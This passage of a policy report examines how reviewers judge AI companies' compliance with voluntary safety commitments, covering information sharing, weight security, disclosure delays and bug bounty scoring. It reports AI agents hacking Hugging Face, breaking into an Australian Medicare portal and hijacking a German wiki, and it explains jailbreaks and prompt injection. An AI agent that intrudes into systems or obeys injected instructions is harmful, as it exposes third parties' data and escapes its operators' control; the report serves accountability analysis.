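Private exchanges between companies leave little public evidence, so reviewers often look at which groups a company has joined. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Wang and colleagues gave all six members a point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks.

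All sixteen signatories had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, but membership earned only the point for joining a forum. The researchers found no evidence that companies used the consortium to exchange sensitive information. They also required that a forum for sharing risks restrict who can join and what members may do with what they learn.

Competitors are more likely to discuss a dangerous capability in a small, closed group than in a large consortium. But the evidence about the Frontier Model Forum shows only what the group is for and that its members have a channel. It doesn't show how many warnings, if any, Meta has sent through that channel.

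OpenAI's January 2025 reply to the Brennan Center gives some reason for caution. OpenAI wrote that it had started a working group in the forum to create a mechanism that "will aim to enable" companies to disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially. The future tense suggests that at least this channel was not yet in use. Members may have already been sharing other information, or OpenAI may have copied an old sentence.

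Wang and colleagues also gave IBM and Salesforce the point for sharing information with companies because both belong to the AI Alliance, another industry group. Their criterion requires sharing information that isn't public, but the only reason they recorded for IBM is its membership. They rejected Inflection's membership of the Partnership on AI and Adobe's work in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity because neither seemed to involve private information. They recorded no reason for treating the AI Alliance differently.

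The Brennan Center had the same problem. It rated Amazon's industry memberships "Partially met" on the cooperation pledge because Amazon described no action "beyond being a member or participant". It rated Google "Commitment met" on the same pledge, though the rating sheet for Google's progress update also lists only memberships.

The scoring also complicates one of Wang and colleagues' main findings, that the forum's six members are the six highest scorers, because membership itself earns two of the 30 points, or 6.7 percentage points. The members' average is about 34 percentage points higher than the other companies', so membership points explain at most a fifth of the gap (own calculation). The rest must come from other differences, such as size or how much a company publishes.

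Companies could show that they actually exchange information without revealing secrets. For example, a forum could publish how many warnings each member sent and received in a year, sorted by broad subject. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute are already better evidence than a membership list, because they let a government body examine the companies' models. The institute announced its agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI later reported that it had given the institute early access to a version of o1.

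### Relying only on what companies publish

Wang and colleagues count only material that companies publish themselves, and the main argument for this rule is fairness. Journalists investigate some companies far more than others, so a rule that admitted leaks would probably penalize OpenAI for its fame and favor less newsworthy companies such as Palantir. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, any company can improve its score by publishing more, and none can complain that an anonymous source decided the result.

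The rule is weak for the same reason. A company that controls the record can leave out failed tests, missed deadlines and staff complaints. It can also raise its score just by writing about existing work, which favours companies with large communications teams. Requiring "publicly verifiable" evidence doesn't solve this, because a reader can verify that Microsoft published a statement about its security controls without being able to verify the controls themselves.

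In practice the researchers relaxed the rule slightly. They cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US AI Safety Institute, for companies' membership of the consortium, and the Frontier Model Forum's website for membership of the forum. These third-party sources are better evidence than a company's own statements. It would have been sensible to say so and to look for more of them.

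A reviewer could use both company material and outside evidence by putting the verdict based on the company's own documents in one column and any outside evidence for or against it in the next, with the company's reply. Readers who distrust leaks could then ignore the second column. This would add considerable work for 16 companies and 30 indicators, but much less if the reviewer did it only where outside evidence exists.

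### Pages that change or disappear

Companies can also alter the record after a reviewer has used it. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep on their websites.

In the best-known case, the White House commitments disappeared from Anthropic's website in early 2025. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the missing passages included the pledges to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic's commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images, also from the Biden years, stayed up. A technical fault is less likely because only some of the Biden-era commitments disappeared, though Anthropic may just have been reorganising the page.

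Jack Clark said Anthropic would still honour the pledges. The company then made a statement to the same effect, which appears in All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. The commitments were back on the list by late August.

Anthropic follows good practice by keeping dated copies of the page, including one from 19 November 2024 and another from 28 August 2025. But those two copies open with identical paragraphs, so a reviewer who compared only them could easily miss that the commitments had disappeared between those dates. A company's own archive contains only the versions it chose to keep. The public learned of the deletion because The Midas Project was watching for changes.

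Changing one page can also undermine documents that refer to it. In April 2025, about six weeks after the deletion, Anthropic submitted a report under a transparency scheme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a question about how the company classifies AI risks by referring readers to the voluntary commitments section of its website. Whenever Anthropic edits that page, the answer will change even though the report keeps its original date.

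Reviewers can create a similar problem for themselves. Wang and colleagues set a cut-off of 31 December 2024, but for some of the points they awarded, they cite pages dated 2025, including Google's list of intended uses for Gemini and Inflection's description of its model's abilities. These are probably undated web pages that they consulted in 2025. Without a copy saved before the cut-off, readers can't tell whether the pages had the same content then.

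A reviewer should save each page with an independent archive on the day of scoring, save the documents it links to, and copy the sentence that earned the point. This takes little work, and if the company later edits the page, the reviewer can show what was there and ask why it changed.

### Company tracking pages

Anthropic also deserves credit for having such a page. Wang and colleagues single it out as a promising practice because it sets the company's commitments beside its actions and shows how promises made to different governments overlap. Anthropic describes the site that contains the page as a single framework for the many reporting requirements AI companies now face. A reviewer who starts there can find in minutes what would take hours to find for another company.

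The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page is still a self-report, and much of it falls in the lower grades of evidence. In one entry, Anthropic writes that before releasing new models "we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks". That is an assertion, though other entries cite published research or an outside certificate. Anthropic lists the related commitments beneath a group of nine numbered actions, so readers can't tell which action corresponds to which commitment.

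The company also introduced both dated copies as an account of how it is "meeting and working towards" its commitments. That phrase covers both finished work and work that has barely begun. Because the page starts from what Anthropic has done, readers may not notice a promise it has done nothing about. Wang and colleagues praised the page but gave Anthropic zero on six of their 30 indicators, including all three about society's greatest challenges.

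A more useful page would start from the promises and set them out in a table. Each row would quote one sentence of the commitments and give the action taken, the date it began, the models it covers and a link to any results. It would also name any outsider who had checked the work and, in the last column, state what the company had not yet done. Inflection's admission that it had no watermarking system would belong in that column.

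## What silence shows and what cannot be seen from outside

Few companies admit, as Inflection did, that they have not yet done something. A company that is breaking a promise usually publishes nothing about it, as does one that is keeping it discreetly. A reviewer who finds no statement therefore has to decide how much its absence proves, which varies considerably between commitments.

### Four meanings of a zero

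Wang and colleagues give a company a zero on an indicator when their search "did not surface" enough documentation from the company to show that it had met the indicator. They do not claim that the company broke its promise. Many readers of a score table will still take a zero as a failure, although it can cover four different situations.

| Situation | Example from the scoring record |
|---|---|
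| The company published nothing relevant | Scale AI on insider threats, as far as the scorers could find |
| The company published too little | Adobe red-teamed its Firefly image model, but the scorers could not tell which risks it covered |
| The reviewer missed what the company published | Amazon on external red-teaming |
| The evidence shows a breach | Possibly Apple, whose bug bounty left out AI systems |

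The scorers wrote "No relevant evidence found" for Amazon's external red-teaming, though they mention the red-teaming in another row. Their source was Amazon's technical report on its Nova models, which they cite in four rows, so they had read the right document but left the fact out of this entry. Even if Amazon deserves its zero, the entry should record that the company published too little about its external red-teaming, rather than nothing.

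OpenAI's zero on insider threats may be a similar case. The scorers recorded "No evidence found", but OpenAI had said in a statement for the November 2023 UK AI Safety Summit that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. The scorers could reasonably have rejected this statement as unsupported, but not on the grounds that it didn't exist.

Some of the recorded reasons don't let a reader tell which situation applies. Apple scored zero on safety evaluations, but the only reason given is that Apple reports safety evaluations, including its models' response rate to adversarial prompts. Presumably the scorers wanted tests for more severe risks, as they did with other companies, but the entry doesn't mention any. For Meta, the reason beside "limiting access to weights" repeats the sentence about insider threats from the row above, so readers can't tell what the scorers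 found on access.

The search method also made breaches hard to find. Wang and colleagues read documents themselves and also asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator. That question would tend to turn up examples of good conduct and rarely a broken promise. The researchers also excluded press reports, the other likely source of evidence of breaches. They acknowledge that their sources are not exhaustive, and they released their search scripts and compiled sources so that others can repeat the work.

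Even Apple's entry is only weak evidence of a breach. The scorers found that Apple had extended its bug bounty to the computing system behind its AI features but not to the AI itself, and they found no other bounty. But Apple had signed only five months before their cut-off, and the commitment has no deadline.

A reviewer can avoid most of this confusion by replacing the single score of zero with four labels: "found nothing", "found too little", "not checked fully" and "found contrary evidence". Sending each company its zeros before publication would also help, since Amazon could have pointed to the missing sentence within a day.

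### How much silence proves

Silence is evidence of noncompliance only to the extent that a compliant company would have published something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the relationship exact:

chance of noncompliance given silence = (n × a) ÷ (n × a + (1 − n) × b)

Here n is the share of companies that the reviewer, before looking at the evidence, thinks are noncompliant, a is the chance that a noncompliant company stays silent, and b is the chance that a compliant company stays silent.

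Suppose that 30 of 100 companies are noncompliant and that all 30 stay silent. If the 70 compliant companies publish evidence 90% of the time, only seven of them are silent. Of the 37 silent companies, 30 are noncompliant, or about 81%. If the compliant companies publish only 20% of the time, 56 of them are silent, and the noncompliant share is 30 out of 86, or about 35% (own calculation). A reviewer who started at 30% has then learned very little from a company's silence.

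The starting estimate matters too. The table keeps the assumption that noncompliant companies are always silent and varies the other two numbers (own calculation).

| Share noncompliant before looking | Compliant companies publish 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 12% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 35% |
| 60% | 94% | 75% | 65% |

A reviewer who already distrusts the companies will find silence damning in almost every column, but in the last column that judgment comes mostly from the reviewer's initial distrust. In the bottom right cell, for example, silence changes the estimate by only five percentage points.

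Overlooking published documents weakens the inference from silence most where it seemed strongest. If the reviewer's search finds only four in five published documents, the 81% falls to about 60%, while the 35% barely changes (own calculation). A reviewer should therefore search hardest for the documents a compliant company would be most likely to publish.

The assumption that noncompliant companies always stay silent is also too simple, because a company can publish a vague statement that looks like compliance. If one noncompliant company in five does so, about 77% of silent companies would still be noncompliant in the 90% case. But a published statement would no longer prove compliance, since about 9% of the companies with one would be noncompliant (own calculation).

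Nobody has measured how often compliant AI companies publish, so all these rates are illustrations. We can still say for which commitments the rate is likely to be high and for which low. Silence about a bounty is strong evidence that there is none, because a company has to advertise one. The exception is a programme for invited researchers, which a company could run without much publicity.

Silence about helping with cancer or climate change is also fairly good evidence of inaction, because companies like to advertise such work. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Silence about information sharing is much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that a company that warns a government or a competitor about a new danger may not have the authority to disclose the exchange on its own.

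Outsiders can check the promise to publish reports without this kind of inference. If a company released a model that the commitment covers and never published a report on it, the company broke the commitment. Any dispute is then about scope or timing, as it was for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What companies disclosed about model weights

The commitment to protect model weights is the hardest to judge when a company discloses nothing. The company has a good reason for silence, since details of how it guards its most valuable files could help thieves. Scores on this commitment were the lowest of the eight.

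OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored two of three points, the highest among the companies that develop advanced models. The table lists the evidence for their scores.

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited to those who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Credited: secure research environments that protect weights | Not credited: no evidence found | Credited: an internal service, AccessManager, that controls access to weights |
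| Microsoft | Credited: security controls specific to its models | Not credited: none described for its Phi models or AI services | Credited: identity checks, and logs of access requests |
| Anthropic | Credited: two-party controls and secure development practices | Credited: a programme named in its security standard | Not credited: access tools, but not specifically for weights |

All of this evidence comes from the companies' own claims or descriptions of their procedures. Some of the boundaries between scoring categories are also debatable. Microsoft logs access requests to spot anomalies and unauthorised access, which is at least part of what an insider threat programme does, but the scorers counted the logs only towards access limits. Two-party control normally means that no employee can carry out a sensitive action alone, which restricts what insiders can do with the weights, yet Anthropic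 got no point for access limits.

The scorers also seem to have treated companies' plans differently. They gave Anthropic credit for saying it "is implementing" its controls, but gave Meta none for saying it intended to detect insider threats. A company that is implementing controls has done more than one that only intends to, but neither statement shows that the protection was in place.

Across the sixteen companies, the scorers gave 37 zeros on this commitment. For 23 of these, they recorded finding essentially nothing. For the other 14, they found something but judged it too general or not about the company's own weights. None of the 37 entries describes a breach. These counts are this report's own, and a few entries could go in either group.

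These results allow a rough check on the 20% figure. Excluding Palantir, which got its points because the scorers decided that these indicators did not apply to it, four of the 15 companies earned the point for a secure environment, three for access limits and one for an insider threat programme. Assume again that 30% of companies are noncompliant and silent, and that every company with a point deserved it. A zero then raises the chance of noncompliance from 30% to about 41% for a secure environment, 38% for access limits and 32% for insider threats (own calculation), so a zero on insider threats is almost uninformative.

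### Companies that release their weights

The commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it means something different for a company that lets anyone download its models. Wang and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 as Meta's flagship model. Meta published the weights in December 2024, before the study's cut-off at the end of that month, so they no longer needed protection from theft.

Meta still had a duty to protect the model's weights before releasing them. If someone had stolen them during testing, Meta would have lost the chance to fix a problem or decide against release. The duty also covers any model Meta keeps to itself. It is therefore useful to ask how a company like Meta protects its models between training and release, and whether it has models it never releases.

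The scorers gave Meta zero because it did not specifically state that it had security practices for the weights of its Llama models. That zero accurately records what they found, but because Meta releases those weights, it is much less worrying as a measure of risk than the same score for a company whose business depends on keeping its weights secret. Stability AI also releases weights, which the scorers noted in another row helps outside researchers do safety work, but it received the same three zeros on this commitment as Scale AI.

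### Could companies safely disclose more?

In reply to companies that cite secrecy, Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security. They suggest that "Pareto improvements" are therefore possible, meaning that companies could tell the public more without harming their security, finances or reputation.

Only Anthropic and Palantir earned a point for insider threats, and no developer earned all three points, so there are few examples of disclosure to draw on. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't prove that disclosure is safe for other companies, because a company with weak defences has more to lose by describing them. It is also hard to know whether Anthropic's disclosure did any harm, since a thief who found it useful would not say so.

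However, companies can meet the criteria by disclosing very little. A company could earn the point for insider threats by stating that it has an insider-threat programme for its models. That statement seems unlikely to help a thief, and it might deter an employee tempted to steal.

Companies' later publications support the researchers. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated that it had invested in safeguards against insider threats and noted that it had described the security architecture of its research supercomputers at a high level. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said it had "insider-risk programs". In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research non-profit METR compared companies' published safety policies and found that 11 of them covered weight security. Companies evidently decided they could safely discuss the subject in public.

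California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights against theft or tampering by "internal or external parties", according to Mayer Brown (2025). A company may redact details to protect its security, but it must describe what it removed and justify the removal as far as it safely can. The White House text had no similar requirement.

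So the researchers' argument holds for basic facts: whether a programme exists, which models it covers, and whether an outsider has examined it. It does not extend to network layouts or the alerts that would detect a theft. The facts that are safest to publish are also the least informative, because a company can truthfully say it has an insider threat programme even if the programme is useless.

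### What documents cannot settle

It is especially hard to tell from documents how thorough the red-teaming was, whether anyone really monitors insiders, and whether safety staff can delay a launch. Companies can publish a good deal about each of these without settling the question.

For red-teaming, a company can report how many testers it used and which subjects they covered. In a 2024 safety update, OpenAI wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of GPT-4o. That figure is specific, but it does not show how many hours the experts worked, which version of the model they used, or what happened when they found a problem.

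Monitoring is even harder to judge, because the company itself may not know how well it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the technology firm Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. The incident involved agents rather than an employee, and it was not a theft of weights. But a company that can miss days of hacking by its own system could also publish a sincere but mistaken description of its internal monitoring.

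A document can show that a safety review takes place before a launch. Google earned its point for empowering its trust and safety team partly on such evidence. But if a review has never stopped a launch, every product may have been ready, or the reviewers may have no real power. The best evidence would be a dated example of a launch that safety staff postponed against the product team's wishes, but companies rarely publish such examples.

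### Insiders and the testing of GPT-4o

The best-known evidence on these questions came from employees. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol for GPT-4o, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Before testing began, the company had already invited staff to a party to celebrate the product. The story relied on three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

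OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but insisted the company had not cut corners, according to Windows Central. The White House did not announce an inquiry. Its spokeswoman said companies had made commitments on safety testing and transparency that President Biden "expects they will meet", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

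The official record differs in tone. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published in August 2024, presents itself as consistent with the company's White House commitments and describes its safety evaluations and some assessments by outside organisations. Both accounts could be accurate, because outside experts could have worked on earlier versions for months while OpenAI's own staff squeezed the final tests for catastrophic risk into a week.

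A week may be enough to test the final version of a model if the company has already tested a very similar version and found it well below the danger level. OpenAI also didn't clearly break the first commitment, which sets no minimum period for red-teaming.

The insiders' account is most valuable as evidence of the order of events. A party invitation sent before the tests, a detail no system card would include, suggests that the leaders did not expect the results to change the launch date. The invitation doesn't prove that they would have launched a dangerous model, but it is better evidence about the power of the safety staff than anything in the official documents. OpenAI's concession about stress partly supports the insiders' account.

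Anonymous employees who describe a company's practices may have a grievance or see only their own part of the work, and readers cannot question them. A reviewer should therefore use their accounts to test particular claims, and read them alongside the company's reply. A company with no leaks may have good practices, loyal staff or strict confidentiality agreements, so a reviewer should not treat the absence of leaks as a sign of compliance.

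### Government testing

A government can examine things that a company would never publish. The agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute show that an outsider had access to their models before and after release, but the public learns little about compliance unless the government publishes what it tested and found.

Recent US practice has been less open than that. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a company had followed the framework. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker,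 2026) reported that the government and companies were working on safety measures in secret, and that lawmakers were complaining that the approach was "ad-hoc".

The testers' independence also matters. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The request does not show that anyone altered a result, but it gives a reviewer less reason to treat a favourable result as the view of a neutral expert, particularly when the White House has announced an agreement with the same companies.

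Testing by a second government would help, since two institutes are less likely to face the same pressures. But in September 2026 the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to submit new models for US review before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Putting the US review first might protect American security interests, but it would also delay the British check and make it more dependent on Washington.

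### Auditors

An auditor could resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure by inspecting the access logs for a company's model weights, interviewing the security staff, trying to break in, and then publishing only its conclusion. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

The six companies in the September 2026 accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to form internal safety teams by that date and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by the end of January. A company can meet the promise on auditors just by signing a contract, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

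An audit's value to a reviewer will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may inspect, and whether anyone outside the company can read the findings, none of which the announcement specifies. An audit of the 2026 accord also may not answer questions about the 2023 text. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company has good technical controls without checking whether only people "whose job function requires it" can access the model weights.

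State law may make some audits mandatory. According to CPO Magazine, a bill that Illinois passed requires an annual third-party audit of security safeguards, and it also requires critical safety failures to be reported within 72 hours.

### Legal duties to disclose

SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that changes what a company's silence means. While the bill was pending, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, described it as turning developers' voluntary commitments on safety evaluations and cybersecurity into law. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

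When publication is mandatory, compliant companies will almost always publish. If 99% of them do, silence raises the chance of noncompliance from 30% to about 98% (own calculation). If a large developer published no framework, that would therefore be strong evidence of a breach of SB 53. It would not by itself prove a breach of the White House commitments, because the two texts require different things.

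The law produces three kinds of evidence, and only some of it is public:

- The safety frameworks and the reports on new models are public. They are still self-reports, though with a penalty behind them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, cites frontier safety laws among its influences and states that the company has "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks. That describes a procedure without showing how well it works.
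- Large developers must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, as ZwillGen (2025) noted. The state may then know a good deal that a reviewer cannot see.
- Employees get new protection if they report certain dangers or violations, one of the main features that Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists.

The whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or within the company. It would not protect someone who told a newspaper about a rushed test, as the OpenAI insiders did. It should still help a reviewer indirectly, since an official investigation can produce public documents, but this may take years.

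SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could steal a company's best model without the company having any duty under that provision to tell California, let alone the public.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long outsiders can remain unaware of a serious breach. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to reconstruct what happened next.

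| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The Australian public learns of the breach | 97 |
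| 23 November | The government releases the emails and messages | 157 |

The intervals are this report's own calculations from the dates. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). At the time of the announcement, officials did not believe the agent had reached anyone's personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

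The public silence had three causes in turn. For up to 54 days OpenAI may not have known about the breach, because it found it during a review of "billions" of past agent runs. For the next 29 days it knew but had not told the agency. After that the Australian government had the email, although it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. A reviewer who searched on 1 July, 1 September and 15 September would have found nothing each time and could not have told these periods apart.

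The breach does not show that OpenAI broke its White House commitments. The agent was an internal system, so the promises about public releases did not cover it, and the promise to work toward sharing information with governments has no deadline. OpenAI also disclosed this incident itself. But when its agents hijacked a German wiki site, the company confirmed it only after Reuters published a story, according to Nolan (2026), who also reported that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

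A strict reporting law would have shortened the delay over Medicare but not removed it. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The first 54 days would have been the same, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident.

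## Bug bounties: one promise and several verdicts

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to judging the fourth commitment, on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because companies usually publish their bounty terms. Reviewers have still reached different verdicts on the same programmes. They often disagreed about what the companies had promised, and one verdict conflicts with the published terms.

In the White House text of July 2023, companies committed to establishing "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The text's only example of a weakness is "unsafe behaviors". The White House kept this wording for the September signatories.

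The commitment mentions unsafe behaviours only in the option of setting up a new bounty. A company that already had a bounty programme could therefore add its chatbot to it, pay only for ordinary security flaws, and claim with some justification that it had kept its promise. But the drafters introduced the commitment by noting that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", and much of the red-teaming they asked for is a search for dangerous behaviour. A bounty that excludes such behaviour is unlikely to uncover what the red team missed.

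### Software flaws and model behaviour

A software flaw is a mistake in the code or settings around a model, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's chats. Anyone who follows the same steps can usually reproduce it, and engineers can fix it. A model-behaviour flaw is a fault in what the model itself does. The best-known example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it explain, say, how to make a weapon. A jailbreak may work on three attempts out of ten, and a model that has learned to refuse it may still answer a reworded version.

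For this reason, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports of bad outputs include statistics on how often those outputs appear for relevant prompts. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the definition used by CVE, the standard public catalogue of security flaws. OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding model safety problems from its bounty, writing that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

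A company may have no immediate fix for a reported problem, but it can still act on the report. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay, suggests that developers could use reports to improve the safeguards on future models. In an extreme case, such as a prompt that reliably gets help with weapons of mass destruction, a company could temporarily withdraw the model.

Prompt injection is a borderline case. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of the user's. The fault is in the model's behaviour, but the result can be stolen data, as in an ordinary break-in, so companies are more willing to pay for reports of it.

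*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that dealt with AI flaws, 90% accepted flaws described in traditional security terms and 71% accepted prompt injection, but only 45% accepted harmful outputs and 27% accepted jailbreaks.

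The same researchers compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most of the incidents involved unsafe content, not technical attacks. This makes the exclusions look more serious, though the database relies on reports from journalists, users and researchers, who can spot an offensive answer far more easily than a stolen model.

### What the reviewers concluded

The earliest review compared here is Adam Jones's *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?* (2024). Jones looked at how companies accepted reports as of February 2024 and sent them test reports to see if the process worked. The results were so poor that a company could have placed in the top five just by listing an email address and answering queries. By contrast, Jones could find every company's press contact within minutes. Google and Nvidia got perfect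 scores.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch was harsher in his comments to Transformer that summer. He said that OpenAI's programme excluded issues with its models even though the commitment covered them. He thought Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied, but left out important problems such as jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. He blamed the commitment's wording, under which "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

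Melissa Heikkilä's review for *MIT Technology Review*, from the same period, was less specific about individual programmes. Wang and colleagues say that she found less evidence of progress on third-party reporting than on red-teaming or watermarking, and that their own results largely agree.

The table compares the verdicts of Jones and Stein-Perlman with the scores for the end of 2024 from Wang and colleagues, who awarded one point for a new bounty, contest or prize and another for including AI in an existing programme.

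| Company | Earlier verdict in 2024 | Wang and colleagues | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stein-Perlman: excludes model issues, despite the promise | 2 of 2 | Facts |
| Google | Jones: perfect score; Stein-Perlman: technically complies | 1 of 2 | Standards |
| Microsoft | Stein-Perlman: technically complies | 2 of 2 | Standards |
| Meta | Stein-Perlman: technically complies | 1 of 2 | Standards |
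| Nvidia | Jones: perfect score | 0 of 2 | Standards |

Nvidia's seemingly contradictory scores are probably both right. Jones asked whether an outsider could report a flaw, and praised Nvidia's contact point for model vulnerabilities as exceptionally clear. Jones was also judging companies by their promises to the British government, which covered clear, public reporting channels but not rewards. Wang and colleagues looked for a reward and found none. Their score fits the White House text better, because the companies promised to "incent" reports and a contact form offers no incentive.

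The reviewers seem to have agreed on the facts about Google. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* announced in October 2023 that Google would extend its existing reward programme to attacks specific to generative AI, and cited its White House promise. Jones counted this in Google's favour, Stein-Perlman objected to what the programme left out, and Wang and colleagues withheld a point because Google had not also set up a new bounty.

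Timing explains little in these five cases, but it would matter more for Anthropic, which expanded its model safety bug bounty in August 2024, six months after Jones's review.

### OpenAI's two points

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI one point for launching a bug bounty and another because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". For both points, they cite only OpenAI's (2023) announcement of the programme, published on 11 April, three months before the company signed the commitments. The announcement invited reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and did not mention model issues. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported the same day that the bounty did not cover model issues.

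OpenAI's terms still excluded model issues when Stein-Perlman criticised the programme. As of 27 July 2024, they listed jailbreaks as out of scope, along with getting a model to write malicious code or to "tell you how to do bad things". OpenAI would pay for a problem with prompts and responses only if it also had a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. People could report other model problems through a separate form, without payment, and OpenAI promised legal protection to those who followed its rules.

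OpenAI's terms included a small exception under which it might reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases". A researcher who had found a jailbreak could hardly count on a reward, and this exception falls well short of a general bounty for unsafe behaviour.

OpenAI probably did not change its terms in the last five months of 2024, before Wang and colleagues' cut-off. When it opened a bounty for safety problems in March 2026, it presented the programme as new. Stein-Perlman was therefore right about what the earlier programme covered, and the reason recorded for OpenAI's second point is wrong.

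OpenAI may still have kept its promise. Its programme already existed in July 2023 and paid for reports of security flaws in ChatGPT, which is an AI system. On the loosest reading, OpenAI met the commitment on the day it signed, without changing anything. A reviewer who accepts that reading could give OpenAI the point for including AI in an existing programme.

OpenAI's point for a new bounty is much harder to justify. Wang and colleagues' own criterion requires a bounty that rewards reports of "model vulnerabilities and safety issues", and says that "Company-wide bounty programs do not count". OpenAI's programme meets neither requirement. Removing the point would tie OpenAI with Anthropic for first place overall.

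Apple got neither point because its bounty covered its computing system but not its AI. OpenAI's two points look even more generous by comparison, since its bounty covered the services around its models but hardly any of the models' output. OpenAI might deserve one point more than Apple, because ChatGPT is more clearly an AI system than Apple's servers are, but a two-point gap is too large.

### What "or" does to the scores

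The companies promised to do one of two things, but Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate indicators. Their reference text for existing programmes replaces the words containing "or" with an ellipsis. A company that chose one option and carried it out fully therefore scored 50%, as if it had kept only half its promise.

Google got no point for a new bounty because, according to the recorded reason, it "did not establish bounties but has an existing bug bounty that includes AI systems". That accurately describes a company that used the other option, extending an existing bounty. Inflection started a bounty but had no existing one to extend, so it could not have scored 100%.

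Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta earned one each, and the other eight companies earned none. The table applies three rules to these scores without correcting them (own calculation).

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| A company must do both | 3 of 16 comply, or 19% |
| One point for each option, as published | 11 of 32 points, or 34.4% |
| Either option is enough | 8 of 16 comply, or 50% |

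Only the last rule follows the text. Five of the 21 missed points belong to companies that had already used the other option (own calculation), so nearly a quarter of the apparent failure comes from the scoring.

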